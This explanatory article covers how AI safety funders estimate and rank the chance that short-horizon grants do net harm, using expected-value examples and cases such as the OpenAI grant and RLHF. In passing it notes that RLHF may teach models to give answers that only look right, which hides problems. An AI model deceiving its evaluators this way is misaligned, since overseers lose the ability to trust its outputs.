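# How grantmakers account for the chance that a short-horizon AI project does harm

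## What funders are ranking and what a negative sign means

AI safety grantmakers are foundations and funds that pay for research, policy work and training that may lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI systems. They turn down many proposals, including good ones, so they have to rank the ones they receive. Some proposals are for short-horizon projects, which funders choose for what they might achieve within about two years. Any of these projects can fail, and some can leave the world worse off than if they had not been funded. A funder who ignores that possibility will rank those projects too high.

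A hypothetical fund has $200,000 left to give this quarter and is choosing between two proposals that each ask for the full amount. One is a course that teaches government officials how to read safety tests of AI models. The other comes from a small research team that wants to develop and publish a training method for making models easier to supervise. The course would do a modest amount of good if it worked. The training method could do far more, but AI companies might also use it to build more capable products sooner, which would leave less time for other safety work. Grantmakers call this a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or speeds up their development.

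### Expected value with a loss in it

The usual tool for such choices is expected value, the average result of a gamble over many plays. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, a guide for donors to a family of pooled charitable funds, explains it with two bets, a 1% chance of winning $100,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. Both have an expected value of $1,000, the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, even though the first pays nothing 99 times in 100.

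Neither of those bets can lose money, though. Suppose the first one also carries a 2% chance of having to pay out $40,000. That lowers its value by $800, to $200, even though the prize and the chance of winning it haven't changed.

Grants work the same way once harm is on the table, and a few terms help to keep the parts separate. The sign of a project is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad. A backfire is an outcome in which the project leaves the world worse than it would have been without the funding. The probability of harm is the funder's credence, meaning degree of belief, that the sign is negative. The size of harm is how bad a backfire would be, on the same scale as the benefit. The simplest formula is then:

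expected effect = (chance of benefit × benefit) − (probability of harm × size of harm)

Here are the two proposals with made-up numbers, in arbitrary points of good done:

| Proposal | Chance of benefit | Benefit | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course for officials | 50% | 20 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Training method | 20% | 100 | 10% | 80 | 20 − 8 = 12 |

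In the remaining cases (half the time for the course, 70% of the time for the training method), nothing much happens. This example is crude, since real projects have a range of outcomes, but it shows the effect of the harm term. The training method looks twice as good as the course if harm is left out, but including harm reduces its lead to 12 points against 10. Both projects cost the same, so their cost-effectiveness estimates (expected effect divided by cost) are 60 points per million dollars for the training method and 50 for the course.

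A small change in the probability of harm would also reverse the ranking. If the probability is 15% rather than 10%, the training method drops to 8 points and the course ranks higher. The two tie at 12.5%, but the training method's expected effect only turns negative above 25%. Between 12.5% and 25%, the method has a positive expected effect but is still the wrong grant, because a grant has to beat the best other use of the same money, which EA Funds calls its opportunity cost. The risk of harm can therefore decide a ranking even when the project is good on balance. Few grantmakers could say with much confidence whether a probability of harm is 10% or 15%.

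The 80 points of harm are a net figure. If the method does 100 points of good by helping supervisors and 180 points of harm by speeding up dangerous development, its total effect is −80. The sign refers to this total. Almost every safety project has some bad side effect, but most don't do more harm than good overall.

All these numbers measure the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual). Suppose an AI company would have found the same training method three months later anyway. Then the project's harm is only the harm done by that three-month head start. The benefit shrinks too, because supervisors would also have had the method three months later.

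The counterfactual should also include other funders. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else would pay for the training method. The grant then makes a difference in only 40% of cases, so its expected effect falls from 12 points to 4.8, leaving aside what the other funder does with the money it saves. The sign stays the same, but the method now ranks well below the course, provided nobody else would pay for the course. Refusing the grant also removes only 3.2 points of expected harm, not the 8 that a funder would count if it ignored the others.

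Grantmakers do not necessarily run calculations like these. EA Funds warns against taking explicit estimates too literally and says its managers may not calculate an expected value for every grant. The harm term still enters qualitatively, because EA Funds tells managers to weigh indirect effects and says that a grant whose negative indirect effects outweigh its direct ones probably should not go ahead.

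### The funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

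Longview Philanthropy mostly advises large donors and runs some funds of its own. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose compiler warns that many of its figures are best guesses, puts Longview's AI safety giving at $60 million in 2025 and about $350 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because the compiler calculated it by doubling the growth in a total on Longview's website over the first half of the year.

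The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which a panel of evaluators advises funders, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. The fund expects $20–40 million in recommendations for 2026, including separate rounds on climate change and animal welfare.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is a smaller pool that opened in December 2023. It is putting about $2 million into the first round of *Lightcone Commons*, a platform Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, where several funders share applications and split the cost of grants.

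The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, many to individuals and very new projects. EA Funds closed it in 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* records that EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026. The launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, reports a seed grant of about $1 million and a typical grant size below $150,000.

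These funders differ in scale, which affects how much each can rely on averages. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution, which is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its entire history. A fund that makes hundreds of small grants can hope that good and bad luck roughly cancel, but no funder can make a $160 million grant several hundred times. Harm doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the grant, though, and a few thousand dollars could pay for publishing something that should have stayed private.

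### Three things that funders call risk

When a funder says a grant is risky, it may mean that the grant will probably achieve nothing, that it might do harm, or that it might embarrass the funder. A grant can easily have one of these risks without the others, and a lot of public writing about "high-risk" giving concerns only the chance of achieving nothing.

In explaining the risk profiles it gives donors, EA Funds is unusually clear in separating grants that may have little or no impact from grants that are net-negative, meaning significantly harmful "all things considered". The profiles cover only the chance of little or no impact. A grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets and has a solid evidence base, is low-risk. The standard high-risk example is a Long-Term Future Fund grant to an independent AI safety researcher, whose work will quite likely turn out not to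 be useful. So a donor who sees "high-risk" on a fund learns that many of its grants may have little or no impact, but not how many might be net-negative.

Accepting many failures is a respectable strategy, which funders call hits-based giving. The Transformative AI Fund describes its funding as "tolerant of failure" and expects an occasional large success to make up for many grants that achieve little. If one grant in twenty is worth 100 points and the other nineteen do nothing, the average is 5 points per grant. But if two of those nineteen each do 40 points of harm, the average drops to 1. So a funder that reasonably tolerates grants that achieve nothing still has to decide what to do about grants that might cause harm.

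Other funders also separate the risk of failure from the risk of harm. The ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) welcomes projects with a high risk of failing, but has a separate criterion under which the fund tries to screen out those with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". The fund worries most about work that speeds up AI progress and about "safety-washing", where a project makes a dangerous AI system look safe and breeds complacency. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists "Why might this grant fail?" and "What are the downsides or risks of this grant?" as separate questions for the investigator. These documents describe what the funders say they look for, but don't show how often they reject a grant because it might do harm.

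"Net-negative" can mean harmful in expectation, or it can mean carrying a risk of significant harm. EA Funds says its grantmakers aim to avoid net-negative grants, which it describes as "those that risk causing significant harm". The training method discussed earlier has an expected effect of +12 and a 10% chance of doing 80 points of harm, so it passes on the first reading and fails on the second. The ARM Fund's wording suggests a threshold that depends on both the probability and the size of the harm, though the fund gives no number for "sufficiently high". Longview calls itself risk-neutral, and a strictly risk-neutral funder would count the possible harm as a loss of 8 points and fund the method.

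The risk of embarrassing the funder is also separate from the risk of doing harm. A grant to an unpopular group can do good despite bad press, and a widely praised paper can speed up dangerous development. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues for bringing in new donors partly because Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, sometimes passes over outstanding opportunities, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Coefficient doesn't say that embarrassment is the reason, but the example shows that a grant can look good for the world and still be a poor fit for a particular funder.

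Sometimes, though, reputation is part of a project's effect on the world. Coefficient notes that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it, so right-of-center groups benefit from funders known to be right-of-center. If a funder's name would drive away a grantee's audience, or a scandal would make officials stop listening to AI safety researchers in general, that loss counts toward the size of the harm. The funder's own discomfort does not count, because including it would make some good projects look dangerous.

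### Why two years matters

Funders make short-horizon grants largely because they believe transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, could be close. Coefficient Giving says this could happen in "the next few years", and in 2025 it set up a team to work out what to fund if it does. It is also hurrying because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The post describing these changes is about speed and scale and doesn't discuss grants that backfire, but that is little evidence that the investigators ignore them.

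A near deadline leaves less time to correct a mistake. If the training method's 80 points of harm build up at 4 points a month, a funder who notices after six months and can still stop the damage limits it to 24 points. A funder who needs twenty months to be sure acts too late to prevent any of the 80 points, and if transformative AI arrives soon afterwards, there may be no time left to repair the damage.

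Waiting for better evidence can reduce the expected harm, but on a short horizon it also gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a six-month trial would halve the probability of harm, from 10% to 5%, and that the benefit builds up evenly over the horizon. With two years to go, a six-month delay loses a quarter of the benefit. The expected benefit falls from 20 to 15 and the expected harm from 8 to 4, so the result is 11, slightly worse than the 12 from funding at once. With ten years to go, the same delay loses only a twentieth of the benefit, and the result is 15. The trial is therefore worth running only on the longer horizon, even though the project and its dangers are the same in both cases.

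A funder who uses a two-year window can also miss harm entirely. If a policy campaign wins a new rule in its first year and provokes a backlash in its third, the funder will count the win but not the backlash. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive within two years might accept that, but the head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking calls such projections uncertain and thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long. A funder with that view has to count the third year too.

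## How an AI safety project can do net harm

A policy campaign that provokes a backlash is only one way a safety project can backfire. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collected the ways he takes seriously because he knew of no good list for the whole field. He doesn't believe AI safety work has done net harm so far, but that view is tentative.

He opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that almost anything people do in AI could have bad side effects, and that he would argue with nearly everyone who felt certain of doing good. Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large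 financial stake in some of the questions below.

Schmied describes most of his pathways in only a sentence, and few have a documented case to support them. The main exception is the worry that safety work speeds up AI.

### Speeding up AI

A project can produce a capabilities externality through its methods, its people, its money or the attention it attracts. The training method in the earlier example would improve products, and the added revenue would pay for stronger models sooner. A fellowship can train safety researchers who then take jobs making models more capable. A grant for safety work at an AI company frees the company's own money for other research. A report on how powerful AI could become may persuade an investor to help build it.

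Successful safety work might even lead companies to release dangerous systems sooner. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire, includes Wei Dai's argument for this. If company leaders won't release a system until a problem they understand is solved, solving it brings the release closer. That leaves less time to solve the problems they don't understand, which wouldn't have stopped them from releasing it. The argument depends on leaders holding systems back over known problems. If they would release the system regardless, solving the problem makes the release safer without bringing it closer.

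Karnofsky would prefer slower AI progress, other things being equal, but he doubts that safety-minded people affect its speed much. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other people want to race. He thinks their staying away would be bad on balance.

Others question whether faster progress is harmful at all. Jamie Harris, commenting on Schmied's list, pointed out that AI might be very beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work does harm by delaying the benefits. Schmied replied that such delays are unimportant to a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the far future matter most. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, since some of them may die waiting for a treatment. A funder who wants the United States to stay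 ahead in AI, which Karnofsky considers a legitimate goal, may also welcome faster progress at American companies.

These disagreements can change whether a project counts as net good or net harmful, even when everyone agrees on what it will do. A funder who thought faster progress was mildly good might count the training method's speed-up as +20 rather than −180, which would change the project's total from −80 to +120.

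### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who worried about AI also helped to start or fund three of the companies now competing to build it. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, listed the connections he found by searching the web. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were early investors in DeepMind. A summit run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, enabled DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to pitch Peter Thiel, their biggest investor. Musk attended a 2015 conference run by the Future of Life Institute, another safety group, and afterwards co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic's investors included Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put in $500 million.

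These links show that safety circles were involved, but not that the companies would have failed without them. When Remmelt asked what would have happened otherwise, nobody in the discussion could say with confidence. Critics argue that each new company adds to the pressure to race, which may cancel out any useful safety research it does. Karnofsky defends such companies by arguing that a company at the frontier can do things outsiders can't, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt and gathering evidence about what advanced systems can do.

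His claim that others would race anyway is more convincing for 2025 than for the years when these companies started. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) names only OpenAI and DeepMind as best fitting its description of a leading group working explicitly towards transformative AI. One more company probably made a bigger difference when the field was that small.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

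That document announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, though it also expected the money to do some good on its own. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to be close enough to influence it and learn from it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

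Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected the following month. He argued that $30 million was too little to matter to an organisation with about a billion dollars behind it, so OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Donors looking for ways to make AI safer would then see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and conclude that it was a good place to donate. Commenters answered that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. They added that the billion dollars was pledged, not cash in hand, so $30 million might be a significant sum. Hoffman thought that would be no better, because the grant would then help expand an organisation whose mission, in his view, increased the risk from AI.

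Six years later, in the discussion under Remmelt's post, Ryan Greenblatt said this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because it bought influence cheaply. Nick Laing replied that neither Greenblatt nor the original announcement had mentioned the danger of speeding up a race. Greenblatt said he would gladly make the race 0.001% faster if that made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but he thought the true speed-up was far larger. Laing's instinct was that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the extra focus, though he said a decent counterargument could change his mind.

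The two were partly arguing about different causes. Greenblatt guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the grant money had done little by comparison, and that most of those people would have worked there without it.

A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had gone over the events with Karnofsky, argued that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, and would probably just have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner than it did in 2019. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On those numbers, $30 million gives an organisation with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If the organisation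 already has $300 million, another $30 million raises its chance only from 95.1% to 96.4%. The size of the harm therefore depends on how much of its pledged funding OpenAI could actually have used.

Karnofsky defended the grant to OpenAI in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, while he was still co-CEO of Open Philanthropy. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, which he called "highly debatable". He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from the company, because the grant had bought a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

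That influence later looked weaker. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Critics concluded that the seat had given little control. Defenders replied that the dismissal could have succeeded, so its failure doesn't show that the grant was a bad bet in 2017. Coefficient Giving's current chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that its early bets in AI had "aged really well", but he was speaking about its AI work in general.

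### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a model. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work, since people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

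Critics see RLHF as a safety method that made a product possible and brought the next generation of models closer. Schmied mentions this criticism as an older form of a worry people now raise about interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and tests of what models can do. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the method had made little difference to commercial progress by then, because other techniques could do nearly as well. He also thought researchers had to get a basic method working before they could study harder problems.

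Both sides can accept that ChatGPT accelerated investment and still disagree about how much of that to blame on safety research. The answer depends on how soon companies would have built an equally usable chatbot without that research. How much RLHF improves safety is also disputed, because a model that learns to please human judges may learn to give answers that only look right, which could hide some problems without fixing them.

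### False assurance

Safety-washing, one of the ARM Fund's main worries, can do harm even if it doesn't make AI systems more capable and everyone involved acts in good faith. For example, a grant might pay for a safety test that a company's model passes, and officials might then stop asking questions about a system that is still dangerous. Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours an alignment technique that works but still does great harm, because people think the problem is closer to solved than it is and move on.

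Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Schmied's list, worries more about safety work that is mostly for show, and he accuses companies such as Anthropic of recruiting naive young people to do it. Karnofsky would dispute this and can point to Anthropic's classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. A better classifier is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether the whole system is safe enough to release.

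An AI safety project can look successful, with users, citations and funding, but achieve nothing or make things worse. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) calls this a "hidden failure".

Safety tools can also create security weaknesses. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Schmied's list noted that security software often has privileged access to the systems it protects and has a long history of giving attackers a way in. A monitor that can read and block everything an AI system does would be an attractive target.

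### Bad regulation and polarisation

Schmied considers it obvious that AI governance work can go badly wrong, but he covers bad regulation in a single clause. The course for officials, which had a 0% probability of harm in the earlier table, could lead to such regulation. Officials might learn to read this year's safety tests and write them into a rule. Two years later, the tests might miss the dangerous abilities of newer models, but companies that pass could still say they comply with the law, and legislators would have moved on to other issues. Declining to fund policy work is also risky. Despite his doubts, Karnofsky sees no way to get the risk from AI down to a low level without government policy playing an important role.

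Advocacy can also turn people against the cause. A campaign might win over one political party so visibly that the other starts opposing bills it would once have supported. Karnofsky thinks AI is especially prone to this because some coalition usually wants the opposite of whatever a project is trying to do, whereas in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. He has also heard many stories of good safety researchers who annoyed the wrong person. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that people annoy each other in every field. Advocates can reply that staying quiet has downsides too, since legislators rarely act on a problem that nobody is arguing about.

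### Concentrating or spreading power

A few AI companies are easier to regulate than many and can more easily agree to slow down, but that leaves a small group in control of a very powerful technology. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made both points in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, and said that small, very powerful groups have historically been bad for everyone else. Spreading the technology widely reduces that danger but makes misuse easier.

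A funder's view of a policy that reduces one AI risk but raises another can depend on how likely it thinks humans are to lose control of AI. Wiblin noted that well-informed people put that chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a policy would halve it but add two percentage points to the risk that a small group seizes power. The policy would remove 25 points of risk by the highest estimate but only 0.05 by the lowest, in which case it would do net harm if the two disasters are equally bad. They may not be, since Schmied suggests that a takeover by humans could be worse than one by AI, and Karnofsky thinks humans might be more likely to inflict suffering deliberately.

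Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that almost anything that touches policy centralises or decentralises power a little, so the chance that it does harm is close to one half. Most AI work touches policy in some way, even alignment research, because its results affect how solvable the problem looks to policymakers and which remedies they consider.

Even work that sounds harmless, such as protecting AI systems from sabotage, might do harm. Wiblin cited a paper from the Center for AI Safety suggesting that the United States and China might avoid an arms race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its systems. Better protection would then remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky answered that countries afraid of sabotage might race anyway. Wiblin also suggested developing policies in both directions and choosing later, but Karnofsky didn't think that was neutral, because nobody knows who will be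 in power when the choice is made.

A project can be worth funding even when it is very uncertain whether its net effect will be good or bad. Suppose it does 10 points of direct good and has a policy side effect of 50 points, equally likely to be good or bad. The total is either +60 or −40, so the probability of harm is 50%, but the expected effect is still +10. If the side effect is 60% likely to be bad, the expected effect falls to zero. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to know whether a project's expected effect is positive or negative.

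Wiblin objected that doubling all safety work at once would surely help. Karnofsky agreed, because some of the errors would cancel out, but he said that a person choosing a single project still has to accept the chance of doing harm. A fund that makes many grants can't rely on errors cancelling out if the grants all have similar effects. If they all centralise power, for example, and that turns out to be a mistake, funding more of them increases the harm.

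### Worse relations with AI systems

Many safety methods restrict what an AI system can do or train it to obey. Schmied fears that if powerful systems behave like humans playing a role, attempts to control them might make them dislike their "oppressors" or leave them less mentally healthy. The systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter in their own right. A grant for a new control technique could then contribute to mistreatment on a huge scale if every company adopted the technique.

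One commenter on Brinkman and colleagues' post suspects that current restrictions already damage the humanlike parts of models, and that constant refusals teach some users to get better at breaking the rules. The commenter acknowledges that these are guesses. Someone who is sure that AI systems have no interests can dismiss the moral harm but not necessarily the practical harm, since a system could become hostile without feeling anything. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about both research on detecting deceptive models and work on model welfare, such as letting a model leave a conversation, so he evidently thinks the field can do both.

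### Crowding out better work

A mediocre project can do harm by pulling people away from a better one. Suppose a new project is worth 10 points, but its lead researcher leaves a team where she would have produced 25, and her replacement produces half that. The old team loses 12.5 points, so the project's net effect is −2.5. This loss is separate from the opportunity cost of the funder's money, because the researcher would have stayed on her old team without the grant. Karnofsky described a larger version, in which an exciting but flawed approach to alignment draws people away from one that would have worked.

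The field's growth can have a slower effect of the same kind. Schmied worries that as the field becomes larger and more professional, it may lose some of its integrity and habit of clear thinking.

Some commenters on Schmied's list went further and argued that AI safety as a whole draws talent, money and attention away from other important problems. Schmied replied that he doubts this is a major factor, given how important AI is. Within the field, Karnofsky thinks there are far more useful projects than people are working on, and he listed 39 of them in the interview. Two projects are therefore less likely to compete for the same idea, but they can still compete for the same experienced researcher.

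### What Schmied left out

Schmied also named several worries that he considers too weak for the main list. One is that only cautious developers will slow down, letting reckless ones get ahead. He thinks events have partly refuted this, since Anthropic has taken the lead and people worry a bit less about China overtaking the United States. He doubts that stories about AI doom in the training data matter much, because companies later train models heavily to do more than reproduce that data. He also doesn't expect failed predictions of disaster to discredit the field, since many safety people no longer make such confident predictions.

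He left out the possibility that humanity's long-run future will be bad, in which case saving humanity could do harm. He argues that AI would most likely spread through the universe even if humans didn't, so this possibility isn't a reason to think AI safety in particular is net negative. He also left out more exotic effects, such as those on whoever might be running our world as a simulation. He admits he is confused about these but assumes that what is good in our world is probably good beyond it too.

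Anthony DiGiovanni challenged that assumption in the comments. He argued that people know of only a tiny and biased sample of the effects their actions could have, so a favourable balance among the known effects is weak evidence about the total. Schmied disagreed, saying that people know enough to make some reasonable guesses, but he didn't fully explain why.

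## Putting the probability and size of harm into the estimate

Even a funder as willing as Schmied to guess about side effects has to turn those guesses into numbers before it can rank projects. It needs to estimate how likely a project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be bad, and how large a bad effect would be compared with a good one.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built these inputs into its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online research tool it released publicly in 2023. The tool compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). The organisation planned to use it on its own research projects. The tool doesn't show how any AI safety funder scores grants.

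### No effect, benefit or harm

Evaluators often account for possible failure with a flat discount. If a project would be worth 10 points but has a 30% chance of failing, they score it 7. This works for projects that might achieve nothing, but it can't represent harm, because even a 100% discount only lowers the value to zero.

Rethink Priorities used a Monte Carlo simulation tool, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The user gives a range of plausible values for each input, such as how much a successful project would lower the risk. In each run, the computer draws a value from every range and then randomly picks whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. A success counts at its full value, a failure as zero and a backfire as a negative number. The tool did this 150,000 times and reported the average and spread of the results.

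Suppose the 10-point project has a 60% chance of working, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 10 points. About 90,000 runs will score +10, 45,000 zero and 15,000 −10. An evaluator could calculate the average of 5 by hand, but the average alone doesn't distinguish this project from one that reliably delivers 5 points. The spread matters to a funder who minds a loss more than it values an equal gain. It also shows when an average depends on a handful of runs.

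For AI projects, the modellers added another layer of chance. They assumed that a project could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe for only a few decades. In many runs, the project makes no difference because a catastrophe happens either both with and without it or not at all. The largest benefit comes from runs where the project prevents extinction, and the largest loss from runs where it causes extinction.

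The modellers measured both in years of human life. They left out outcomes that might be as bad as extinction but wouldn't kill everyone, and didn't model changes in how well a surviving civilisation does. So several harms on Schmied's list, such as a small group seizing power or people mistreating AI systems, count only if they also make a deadly catastrophe more likely.

### The placeholder values for a large AI project

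The tool's example projects included a multibillion-dollar "AI Misalignment Megaproject" to deal with AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend. According to users, the project's placeholder values were a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance of benefit and a 30% chance of harm. The placeholder for the size of the harm was 30% of the size of the benefit.

The written documentation doesn't list these numbers and says only that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk by default. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy used the same structure and defined the size of a bad effect relative to the reduction in risk that the project would have achieved if it had succeeded. This supports the users' reading of the 30% figure, which is easy to misread as a 30% rise in the total risk of extinction.

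If a success is worth 1, the calculation is:

- chance of benefit = 2.7% × 70% = 1.89%
- probability of harm = 2.7% × 30% = 0.81%
- expected effect = (0.0189 × 1) − (0.0081 × 0.3) = 0.0165

Leaving out the harm would give 0.0189, so including it lowers the estimate by about 13%. The expected effect would turn negative only if the harm were more than 2.33 times as large as the benefit (0.0189 ÷ 0.0081). The 97.3% chance of no effect doesn't change this break-even point, because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion.

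More generally, if the harm is *h* times as large as the benefit, the expected effect is zero when the chance of harm, given that the project has some effect, is 1 ÷ (1 + *h*):

| Size of harm relative to benefit | Break-even chance of harm, given an effect |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2.33 | 30% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

Comparing the size of the possible harm with the size of the possible benefit helps a funder who has only a rough idea of the probabilities. If a backfire would be about as bad as a success would be good, the funder only has to judge whether the project is more likely to help or to hurt. If a backfire could be 100 times as bad, a 2% chance of one is too much.

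The megaproject has a comfortable margin mainly because its harm is less than a third of its benefit, and there is little reason to trust that ratio. The modellers had hoped to base the placeholder values on the best evidence and expert opinion, but they couldn't agree on them. In the comments on the announcement, Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in the placeholders. One user replied that people would adopt the defaults anyway, and Rethink Priorities called this a fair criticism.

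Another user noticed that, in the same tool, the megaproject was more likely to have no effect than a small AI project was. One would expect spending billions of dollars to make both success and harm more likely, and the modellers agreed. One of them also found it plausible that the megaproject should have a higher chance of having an effect but a lower chance that the effect is good. For example, if the chance of an effect is 10%, and an effect has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being harmful, the expected effect is 0.048. That is almost three times as high as before, but the probability of harm rises from 0.8% to 4%.

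### What counts as no effect

One commenter objected that hardly any project has an effect of exactly zero. An evaluator could instead set the chance of no effect to zero and make the effects smaller. The megaproject would then have a 70% chance of gaining 0.027 and a 30% chance of losing 0.0081. Its expected effect would still be 0.0165, but its probability of harm would rise from 0.81% to 30%.

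The modellers answered that "no effect" meant the project had averted no disaster, even if it had changed the odds of one. They also ignored side effects too small or unpredictable to change the results. That is reasonable for calculating an average, but a fund that rejects any project with a probability of harm above, say, 10% would pass or fail the megaproject depending on whether the evaluator treated tiny effects as zero. Such a fund needs to say how large a negative effect has to be before it counts.

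An estimate can also easily leave out harm by accident. One user of Rethink Priorities' tool took the megaproject's chance of success to be 3% and calculated that it would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century, for $8–20 billion. But the 3% was the chance of having any effect, good or bad, rounded up from 2.7%, and the calculation didn't include backfire. If the result is proportional to the chance of success, replacing 3% with the net figure of 1.65% lowers the estimated risk reduction to about 0.33%.

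*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), a review written some years before it was published, also uses the 0.6% figure. It mentions the chance of a negative outcome separately and converts the figure to $1.6–4 million per basis point (0.01%) of risk removed. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point. Using the corrected 0.33% would raise that to roughly $240–610 million, so the arithmetic error affected the estimate far more than leaving out the harm did.

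NunoSempere also estimated that the AI safety community reduces existential risk at a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. He counted only the positive part of its effect because he considered technical safety research relatively harmless, but he acknowledged that the community's total effect might be negative. If there were a 25% chance that the community had raised the risk by the same amount it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected reduction would be half as large (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5) and each basis point would cost twice as much.

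He suggested that a funder could respond to this possibility by choosing only projects that look robustly good, accepting a lower expected value, or deciding that safety work has already drawn so much attention to AI that a little more won't matter. His example of a robustly good choice was interpretability, though Schmied notes that some people now worry about it too. Of the three responses, only accepting a lower expected value puts the harm into the estimate.

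Cost per basis point is also an awkward unit when a grant can do harm. Suppose three $1 million grants have effects of +4, 0 and −2 basis points. Their costs per point are $250,000, infinity and −$500,000, which have no meaningful average, but their effects per $1 million average 0.67 points. Rethink Priorities likewise preferred to report benefit per $1,000 because so many of its simulated projects achieved nothing.

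### How the harm term changes a ranking

Suppose a fund is comparing two projects that cost the same:

| Project | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Expected effect without harm | Expected effect with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% chance of +10 | 5% chance of −10 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 25% chance of +20 | 15% chance of −20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

B is clearly ahead until the fund includes harm, which lowers A's value by 17% and B's by 60%, putting A ahead. A flat 20% discount on every project would have left B in the lead, by 4.0 to 2.4.

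The two projects would tie if B's probability of harm were 12.5%. A fund that exaggerates the danger of every project can also rank them in the wrong order, because the errors don't cancel out. If the true probabilities of harm were 20% lower for both projects, each would be worth 2.6 points. If they were lower still, B would rank higher.

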